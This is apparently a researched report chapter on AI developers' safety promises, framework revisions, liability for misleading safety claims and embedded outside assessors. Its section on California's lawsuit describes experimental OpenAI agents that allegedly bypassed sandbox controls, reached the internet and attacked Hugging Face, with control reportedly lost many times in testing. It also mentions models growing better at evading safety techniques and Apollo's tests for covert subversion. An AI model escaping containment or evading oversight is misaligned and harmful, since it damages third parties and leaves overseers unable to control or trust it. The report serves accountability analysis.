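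In 2023 the US government persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for public evidence that the companies had kept these commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the original wording, and gave a company a point for an item only if its own public documents showed that it had met it. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item, using documents published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

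The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%. Average scores for individual commitments varied even more.

| Commitment or item | Result | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% on average | Many companies passed automatically because they made no such models; those that did averaged 84% |
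| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model | 17% on average | Eleven companies scored zero |
| Reporting what models can do | All 16 companies | This also helps to sell them |
| Empowering trust and safety teams | 2 of 16 companies | Only Google and Inflection published enough to earn the point |

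The last item is the closest to internal oversight, and OpenAI missed it despite its high total. The companies did best on items that also attract customers, and much worse on showing that safety staff have any power.

A score of zero does not prove that a company broke a commitment, because the companies had not promised to publish evidence for most of their commitments. Security is the clearest example, since a developer that protects its model weights well may have good reason not to describe how. However, Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had published something on every security item. The scores can also be too high. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

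Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had constrained a company, because it could have tested its models and joined an industry forum without signing anything. The government had created no way to find out which decisions the commitments changed, and companies faced no penalty for breaking their promises to it.

### Rewriting the safety frameworks

A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every available version of the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. A change counted if it affected, for instance, when a promise applied, how strongly it bound the company or what would follow from a test result. Of 306 such changes to existing promises, 230 (75%) weakened a promise, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers also added 173 new promises.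 If these count as improvements, a little under half of all changes were for the worse, which is still a high share for documents that companies present as steadily improving.

Developers were less open about weakening promises than about strengthening them. Most published descriptions of their changes, and Zhu checked whether a reader could learn of each change from them. The descriptions failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakened promises, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. For instance, Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research had included a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new version referred only to "historical rates", but the company announced that it had sharpened its definitions. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published no description of any of its four revisions.

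Zhu considers two explanations. The first is that the people who write a summary may miss some small changes, but then they should miss improvements as often as cuts. The second, decoupling, fits the pattern better, though Zhu does not claim that anyone hid changes on purpose. Staff may be keener to describe the new features they worked on. One weakness of the study is that Claude models did much of the classifying, and no person other than Zhu checked it independently. When other models reclassified a sample, they often disagreed about whether a description was clear enough, but this hardly affected the overall figures.

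A developer that weakens a promise has not necessarily broken it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that the developer might have simplified its public document while tightening its internal rules, or might have learned that a threshold was in the wrong place. Outsiders can't tell whether this is the case unless the developer explains the change. Tonello suggests sorting changes to climate targets into three kinds, which also apply to AI: a company may be correcting its measurements, admitting that its original plan was unrealistic, or retreating from the goal. In the first two cases, it can normally explain what it got wrong and what it will do instead.

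#### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, is the most important of these changes. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would stop training or releasing models if it could not keep the risks acceptable, and version 3.0 dropped this. It also moved some of the toughest security standards, meant to stop foreign governments from stealing Anthropic's models, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards already in place, added a public list of safety goals that it does not regard as binding, and promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months.

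Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so reaching one did not persuade anybody else to act. Governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. And some of the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone; according to the research organisation RAND, one security standard is "currently not possible" for anyone. In the policy, Anthropic also argued that if it paused while less careful competitors continued, the world could end up less safe. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, mention the further argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because admitting it would trigger very expensive safeguards.

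Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, according to thezvi's commentary on the change, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) records that the policy director of METR, an organisation that tests AI models and had helped Anthropic develop the original policy, worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. Without a fixed line, a company can accept a little more risk each time and never reach the point where it has to stop.

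The old promise was weaker than most people believed. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards only in an extreme emergency, but a footnote in the second version, from October 2024, allowed it whenever a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund, who had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, disliked the revision at first but later accepted it, because they would rather have an honest policy than one the company won't follow. They still criticise Anthropic for letting people think that the promise was binding.

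They are probably right about honesty. Decoupling means keeping an impressive policy that doesn't affect practice, and Anthropic instead brought its policy closer to what it was prepared to do. It accepted a good deal of criticism for this, which a company interested only in its image might have avoided by keeping the promise and relying on the footnote. But Zhu counted 86 significant changes in the revision and found that Anthropic's explanation left out 27 of them, such as dropping a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

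For a reader of safety announcements, the timing of a policy change matters more than the tone of the announcement. Anthropic changed the policy before it reached the higher levels, so it never had to act on its promise to pause. A public promise constrains a company only if changing it would hurt the company nearly as much as breaking it. Since the company can rewrite its own framework, a promise about models several years away mainly reflects its leaders' current intentions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0.

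### Whether promises head off regulation

Some critics think voluntary commitments do harm even when companies keep them. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use safety tests and voluntary standards to present themselves as the natural authorities on AI risk, so that lawmakers leave the rules to them. They quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote in response to a 2024 California bill that the immaturity of AI testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". They don't claim the safety work is useless, and a useful test can still have this political effect.

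The pay plans are the best evidence that voluntary promises can head off stronger measures, because companies that adopted even an empty plan faced fewer real reforms afterwards. The history of AI safety frameworks is less clear. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish such frameworks, and Anthropic counts this as a success of its original policy, which it had hoped would inform legislation. So the voluntary promises did not prevent regulation altogether. But a law that lets companies write their own frameworks, and revise them if they explain why, is close to what a company would choose if it had to have a law. Nobody can know what legislators would have passed without the frameworks.

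A company's lobbying is a better guide to its motives than its framework. As Williams and Freund point out, if Anthropic can't adopt strong safeguards unless its competitors do too, it has good reason to campaign for a law that binds them all. They thought its efforts fell short of what its own argument required, though they acknowledged the difficult political climate. It is hard to believe a developer that cites competition as its reason for weakening a promise and then opposes rules that would bind its competitors.

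### Promises without a number

Companies often missed their emissions targets without anyone noticing, even though a target with an amount and a date is about the easiest kind of promise to check. If a company promises to cut its emissions by 24% by 2020, anyone with its emissions figures can calculate whether it did, even if the company no longer mentions the target. Researchers did this for many of the targets that companies had stopped mentioning.

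Nobody can do the same for a promise to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, because there is no agreed way to measure the risk and there may never be a catastrophe to count. Anthropic admits that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It says it therefore can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but that the tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. A critic will struggle to prove that a company ignored a threshold if the company itself doesn't know whether its model has crossed it.

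Promises about actions are easier to check. For example, anyone can see whether Anthropic has published a risk report within six months of the last one. Such promises are useful, but a company can keep them while its models become more dangerous. Tonello similarly notes that a company can have independently checked emissions figures and still be far off its target. A promise that ties an action to a result is better. For instance, a developer could promise to delay a release by at least a month whenever outside testers get past a named safeguard. Critics could then catch a breach without measuring the risk of a catastrophe, although they would still need to hear from the testers.

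## Legal liability for misleading safety statements

A developer that announces a safety review it never held may lose nothing unless somebody can punish it. Laws against misleading statements can provide that punishment, turning cheap talk into a costly signal. Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over records, which raises the chance of detection, *p*. A lie is deterred when *p* × *F* > *B*, where *F* is the penalty and *B* is the benefit of lying. But companies can easily avoid liability under American law by being vague.

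### Puffery

Courts call vague self-praise "puffery" and usually refuse to hold companies liable for it, because they think no reasonable investor would rely on it. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders sued the health insurer after the government stopped it from enrolling new customers in its Medicare plans. Cigna had published a code of ethics that stressed integrity, and told investors it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules. A federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim and called the code's statements "a textbook example of puffery".

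The same court had ruled the other way in *Meyer v. JinkoSolar* (2014), a suit against a Chinese solar panel maker. JinkoSolar's prospectus described its pollution-control equipment and mentioned environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day. The shareholders alleged that the equipment was already failing to stop serious pollution when the company sold its shares. The court allowed the suit to continue because such a description could lead investors to think the company's precautions were reasonably effective.

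By this reasoning, an AI developer can safely write "our oversight is robust" but takes a legal risk if it writes "staff monitor every test around the clock". That risk is a good reason for readers to give the second sentence more weight, though it also gives the developer's lawyers cause to delete it.

Sweeping praise can still be risky when a company knows something that contradicts it. In 2018, after the first of two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX, Boeing told the public that the aircraft was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". By then, an internal review had identified a safety issue in the plane's flight-control software. In 2022, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle the SEC's charges that it had misled investors, but it neither admitted nor denied the charges. Because Boeing settled, no judge decided whether its statement about the plane's safety was puffery.

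### Board records and public claims

Shareholders can sometimes compare what directors told the public with what they did in private. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations, whose directors have a duty to oversee the company's main risks. *Risk Management and the Board of Directors* (Lipton, Neff and colleagues, 2022) traces the modern form of this duty to the 1996 *Caremark* decision. Directors breach it only if they completely fail to set up a system for reporting problems, or if they have one and deliberately ignore its warnings.

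Delaware judges regularly dismissed claims that directors had failed to oversee risk until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, had recalled all its products in 2015 after a listeria outbreak killed three people. Its board had no food safety committee, and its minutes showed no regular discussion of the subject. The company replied that government inspectors visited its plants and that managers received safety reports. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because none of this showed that the board itself had tried to oversee the risk.

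The Boeing litigation is closer to the problem of safety announcements. The two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed shareholders to sue the directors. Lipton and colleagues recount that the judge emphasised that the minutes showed little sign that directors had engaged with safety. She credited allegations that no committee was directly responsible for it and that managers had no set procedure for reporting safety problems to the board.

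Boeing's lead director, David Calhoun, told reporters that the board met very quickly after the first crash and considered grounding the aircraft. According to the shareholders' complaint, which drew on Boeing's own records, the directors first discussed the crash together more than three weeks later, on an optional call, and did not consider grounding. The judge took the false claims as a further sign that the directors knew they had fallen short. If Calhoun had said only that the board took safety seriously, the shareholders would have had no date or decision to check.

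Shareholders obtained the records under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which works roughly as follows.

1. A shareholder sends the company a sworn demand that explains why the shareholder wants the records. Investigating wrongdoing is a valid purpose if the shareholder has a credible basis for suspicion, such as a fatal outbreak or crash.
2. The company has five business days to respond. If it refuses, the shareholder can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order an inspection.
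3. The company produces the board's minutes and presentations, and sometimes emails. Boeing handed over more than 44,000 documents.
4. The shareholder looks for evidence of oversight. If the company had to produce any such evidence and there is none, a judge may infer that the oversight did not happen.
5. The shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf. A judge assumes that the detailed allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of duty.

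In both cases the shareholders won only the right to continue their suits. The Boeing directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company, so no trial tested the allegations. In March 2025 Delaware made the procedure harder to use, with amendments that generally limit shareholders to formal records, such as minutes and the materials given to directors, and make it difficult to obtain emails.

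The law also gives companies a reason to set up committees even if the committees do little. A judge dismissed a claim against the directors of the energy company NiSource because its board had a committee responsible for risks that included explosions. In a later edition of the guide, Lipton, Cain and colleagues write that such structures "can go a long way in protecting directors" and advise boards to keep a clear record of their oversight. This is sensible legal advice, but minutes are somewhat less informative when they are written for a future judge rather than for the board.

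The existence of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would probably defeat a claim like the one in *Marchand*, that the board had set up no oversight. A claim like the one against Boeing's directors would depend on what the committee knew about earlier containment failures and what it did about them. An OpenAI shareholder could learn this by obtaining the minutes, unless the shareholder had signed away the right to inspect them.

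### Laws that cover AI safety statements

Directors' duties protect the company and its shareholders. Other rules cover statements to the public, to customers or to people buying shares.

| Rule | Conduct covered | Who can sue | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about following the developer's own safety framework | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
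| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | False statements and failures to report | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | Statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices | The FTC | Usually a binding order, with fines for breaking it |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | State attorney general and some private parties | Court orders, and up to $2,500 per violation in the state's cases |
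| Federal Securities Act | Untrue or misleading statements in the documents for a share sale | Investors who bought the shares | Compensation for losses |

SB 53 comes closest to a law against safetywashing, but it has two limits. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. It also may not cover misleading claims about dangers smaller than a catastrophic risk, unless the claims are about following the safety framework. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

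An early dispute shows that even a claim about the framework can be hard to prove false. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against misalignment in models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said the model had reached this level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous".

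OpenAI may have been right about what it meant. But if ambiguity is a good defence, developers benefit from writing ambiguous frameworks. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a similar approach to safety frameworks would remove much of this advantage.

The FTC has broader powers over deception, but it focuses on consumers. It might have to show that customers cared how OpenAI or Anthropic tested models internally, which is less obvious than their concern about privacy. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed in October 2026 that it had sent both companies demands for information about possible consumer protection violations. According to Axios, the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later that month it also demanded testimony from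 Anthropic executives. The FTC is investigating and has not accused either company of deception, but its demands could give officials internal records to compare with the companies' public statements.

### Anthropic's prospectus

When a company sells shares to the public for the first time, it registers the sale with the SEC in a document that includes its prospectus. If the document contains an important false statement when it takes effect, or leaves out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading, investors can sue. They generally don't have to prove that the company was careless or intended to mislead them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't use this defence.

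Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, opens with an unusually full account of who controls the company. It describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over a majority of board seats and a single share, held through a company of the seven co-founders, that will carry 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Anthropic also calls itself a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, a status that exempts companies from some requirements for independent directors.

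These are specific claims, and lawyers can compare them with Anthropic's charter. A softer claim on the same page is that the trust "is intended to operate as an independent body of financially disinterested trustees". To show that this was false, an investor would have to prove what Anthropic intended. The exact voting rules are therefore better evidence, and they do not all favour the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

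These rules show who can choose the directors and who can overrule the trust, but not whether the directors or the trust has ever stopped a release. Once Anthropic's shares are listed, Item 407(h) will also require it to describe the board's role in risk oversight every year, but that description can be as general as those of other listed companies.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that warnings to investors fill about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Some of the warnings concern its ability to oversee its models, which write a growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. Misaligned models could therefore undermine that work. The models have also become better at getting around some safety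 techniques, and Anthropic warns that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

That "may" matters legally because some courts have held that a company misleads investors if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. If Anthropic's staff already knew that their measurements had become less reliable, the sentence could be misleading even though it sounds candid.

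Commentators disagree about how candid Anthropic's IPO filing is. Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest from any company trying to go public, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. They can both be right, because Nolan compares Anthropic with ordinary companies and Mowshowitz compares it with its own usual statements. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic tells investors a great deal about the risks to them but tells the public very little about the risks to everyone else. Securities law encourages this imbalance because it compensates people who lose money on shares.

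The warnings deserve less weight than the voting rules because companies are rarely sued for warning of too much. A careless AI developer would probably follow its lawyers' advice and list most of the same dangers as a careful one. Claims that reassure investors carry more legal risk, and the law that partly protects listed companies' forecasts does not cover initial public offerings.

### California's case against OpenAI

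On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's for-profit company over the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, or sandboxes, strong enough to keep them from escaping and doing real damage. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight.

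Bonta makes these allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase meaning the plaintiff believes them but may not have direct proof. No court has ruled on them. But the two sides agree on some facts, as the table shows.

| Subject | OpenAI's position | California's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Experimental models bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet | OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and that its test environment had flaws |
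| Monitoring | OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later, and has since added monitoring | OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks |
| Other incidents | OpenAI has publicly disclosed 27 | OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing |
| Openness | OpenAI published a technical report and an independent report, and notified affected organisations | OpenAI obstructed the investigation and would not give details of all the incidents it knew about |

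The figure of 27 comes from Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), which draws on the complaint. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had published at most about a third of its incidents. This could be selective disclosure, but the incidents could also differ greatly in seriousness, and OpenAI might still have been investigating some of them. A list of all the incidents and their severity would help settle this.

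California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's investigative subpoenas mainly with material that was already public. Bonta describes the response as "a smattering of publicly available information", along with the company's own blog posts and a few dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders. The state served one subpoena on September 30, less than seven weeks before it sued, so OpenAI may argue that it needed more time.

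In response, an OpenAI spokesperson quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned model activity, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing more incidents. The spokesperson also said the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and promised that the company would keep engaging constructively with the attorney general's office.

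This is a reasonable answer to the charge of secrecy after July, but a much weaker one to the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told people before the attack and what it knew at the time. Other developers may well have had similar incidents, but that would not make OpenAI's assurances true.

Four days before California sued OpenAI, several nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same state law. The private suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), sought court orders, not money.

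Puffery could become a central question in California's case. "Robust monitoring" sounds like the vague language that the court excused in *Singh v. Cigna*, while a claim of constant oversight of tests is closer to JinkoSolar's statement that it had teams on duty 24 hours a day. California would have a stronger case if it could show that OpenAI knew of gaps when it gave the assurances. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), from other states' attorneys general, quotes a press report that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. This evidence is second-hand and does not show who at OpenAI knew.

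The state could also try to tie the vague word "robust" to a firmer promise. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework calls for. If he can show that the framework required particular monitoring and that OpenAI lacked it, the vagueness of "robust" will matter much less.

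### What a $1 million fine is worth

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, but its safety committee needs two more weeks to finish its review. As in the earlier example, a two-week delay would cost $40 million in sales. The developer could release the model on time and falsely announce that the committee had completed the review. If the chance of detection is 10% and the maximum fine is $1 million, the expected fine is

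0.10 × $1 million = $100,000

A $1 million penalty would not deter a developer from lying about safety if the lie secured an on-time release worth $40 million. Even if detection were certain, the developer would come out $39 million ahead. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty would be $100,000, and the actual penalty would have to exceed $400 million to deter the lie. A prosecutor might count each false statement as a separate violation, but would need more than 400 of them to exceed that amount.

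A fine of $1 million would have little effect on a large developer. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day, so the fine would equal roughly eight minutes of its revenue.

California's Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000. But the law punishes deceptive practices, so a court can instead count how often a company misled people. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. If a judge found that OpenAI had misled 100,000 customers and counted each as one violation by each defendant, the maximum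 would be $500 million.

A lie that is discovered can also have costs besides fines. The amounts below are invented, but they illustrate how much those other costs could matter.

| Consequence if the lie comes to light | Cost |
|---|---|
| Fine | $1 million |
| Court order that delays later releases | $40 million |
| Settlement with investors | $60 million |
| Customers who leave | $150 million |
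| **Total** | **$251 million** |

At a 10% chance of detection, the expected cost is now $25.1 million. The lie is still profitable unless the chance of detection rises above about 16%. The fine is only 0.4% of the total cost, so its main value may be in giving officials a reason to investigate.

#### Court orders

A court order that restricts testing or delays a model can hurt a developer more than any fine. California has asked for orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the danger it says they pose. An order can also greatly increase the penalty for later lies. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken an earlier FTC order on privacy. But a developer that is not yet under an order may give this larger penalty little weight, because it would face it only after misleading people, getting caught and then doing it again.

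#### Investor suits

The largest claims could come from investors. If a company sold $20 billion of shares and their price fell 5% when the truth about its safety oversight came out, buyers would have lost $1 billion. They would probably recover much less, since most such cases settle. The company's insurers also often pay part of the settlement. Investors' losses depend on the share price rather than on the danger to the public, so if the false statement allowed an early release that made the company more valuable, they might have no loss to claim.

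#### Lost trust

The $150 million for lost customers is the least certain figure in the table. Most companies that missed their 2020 emissions targets faced no visible penalty. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to problems with its models and stronger competition. This is one commentator's reading, but it suggests that customers respond faster to a disappointing model than to doubts about who reviewed it. Businesses that run AI agents on their own systems may be more sensitive, since a false claim about containment could cause them direct losses.

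### Clearer statements or vaguer ones

Liability can improve safety statements by making staff check them. A lawyer who knows that a judge may read a committee's minutes will ask whether the committee met before approving a statement that it did. Such checks help most with simple facts that the company already has on record.

The easier response, though, is to leave out specific facts. A developer can write "we have strong governance processes" instead of "the committee reviewed the model on June 3", and the vaguer statement will usually be safer in court. Listed companies already do something similar with their risk warnings, and companies whose peers had faced environmental lawsuits said less about the past. Higher fines alone could make this worse, because they increase the penalty for specific false statements while vague ones still carry almost none.

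A better rule would require companies to disclose specific facts and would penalize false statements. US companies must already report how many times their boards met, and a general claim of strong governance would not satisfy that requirement. An AI law could similarly require a developer to report how many releases its oversight body reviewed, delayed and refused. A company could still arrange easy reviews to improve its totals, but it would have to report the figures. Existing laws do some of this. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and makes them liable for not following it, but lets them decide how precise to make it.

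The outcome of California's case could also affect how developers write. If the court treats "robust monitoring" as puffery, lawyers will know which adjectives are safe to use. If it holds OpenAI liable because the company knew the words were untrue, vague assurances will become riskier, and developers will have more reason to check whether their monitoring works before they praise it. But a company might prefer not to investigate if ignorance is a good defence. Independent audits, which Illinois will require of large developers from 2028, would make ignorance harder to claim.

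## Outside assessors and employees as checks on company claims

A penalty for false statements deters only if someone can discover that a statement is false, and people who can see inside the company are best placed to do so. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with continuing access inside an AI developer. Employees already have such access, and some have told outsiders things that management had not.

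### What an outside check needs

An assessor has to see the relevant records, ask the right question, be willing to report the answer and be free to publish it. Then somebody with power over the company has to act. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chances of these five things are 80%, 50%, 90%, 50% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The chance that a false safety claim leads to a penalty is then

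0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.09

Complete access would raise this 9% only to about 11%, while complete freedom to publish would double it to 18%. A developer can therefore offer an assessor impressive access and still have little to fear.

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat show how much it can matter how auditors are chosen and paid. The law required certain factories to hire private auditors, who reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors for accuracy.

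Auditors working under the usual system reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Because the researchers changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, it is unclear which change had the largest effect.

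How assessors choose what to examine also matters. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports another experiment that the same team ran in Gujarat over the same period. The researchers doubled the rate of official inspections at some factories but chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the random visits than on the visits officials had chosen themselves, so an assessor who can follow a suspicion is probably more useful than one who works through an agreed list.

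Companies that have their sustainability reports checked often buy "limited assurance", in which the provider concludes only that it noticed nothing to suggest the report was wrong. The strength of that conclusion depends heavily on how hard the provider looked. *Assurance on Sustainability Reports* (Simnett, Vanstraelen and Chua, 2009) studied 2,113 companies in 31 countries and found that those with more need to build credibility and reputation were more likely to buy assurance. Buying assurance is therefore weak evidence about a company's conduct, although the check may catch errors.

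Outside assessors of AI developers need access well before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. An assessor who sees only the model can't judge those risks. Apollo's companion piece, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), proposes that assessors try to confirm or refute specific safety claims, and warns that embedding them "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions.

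### The two schemes compared

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. Сизов's Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), describes the terms in more detail.

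A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its own terms in full, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the other organisations' terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The entry on internal messages comes from Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale, who spoke to NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

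| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | A separate task for each: covert subversion (Apollo), models' internal workings (Goodfire), one large training run and the monitoring systems (METR), alignment tests (Transluce) |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with an employee who is not on an approved list |
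| Internal messages | Internal tools roughly matching those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | No assessor can read the company's Slack |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Delay | None in the terms that Сизов reports | OpenAI wants time to fix problems before publication |
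| Veto | None over publication | Transluce controls its own text but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Disputes | METR can publicly call a redaction unjustified | OpenAI's executives, then the Safety and Security Committee |

Anthropic's terms for METR are better than OpenAI's terms for Apollo on most points, especially those covering employees. METR can learn from a casual conversation with an employee that it has been asking the wrong question. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

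Under OpenAI's scheme, the Safety and Security Committee receives Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This is valuable because the committee can delay a release, even if the public never reads the findings. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the committee isn't fully independent, but it is further from the product teams than an executive would be.

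The assessors' financial positions differ. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR's independence at Anthropic rests partly on Anthropic's own criteria, which say evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Goodfire's position is less clear, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire isn't desperate to please OpenAI, but the possibility of being bought by its client makes it harder to regard as an outsider.

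This is still an improvement on OpenAI's earlier contracts. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) show that assessors needed written approval before publishing, and one excerpt treated the terms of the agreement as confidential. Readers of an assessment made under those terms could not tell whether OpenAI had removed anything important. Under the 2026 agreements, Apollo and Transluce can tell readers how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions.

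### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. METR could also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

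Anthropic's public sentence was a mild case of selective disclosure. It matched the company's best estimate, so it was not a lie, but it left out how close the estimate was and how unsure the company was about it. To correct the impression, an outsider needed both the private report and the freedom to publish.

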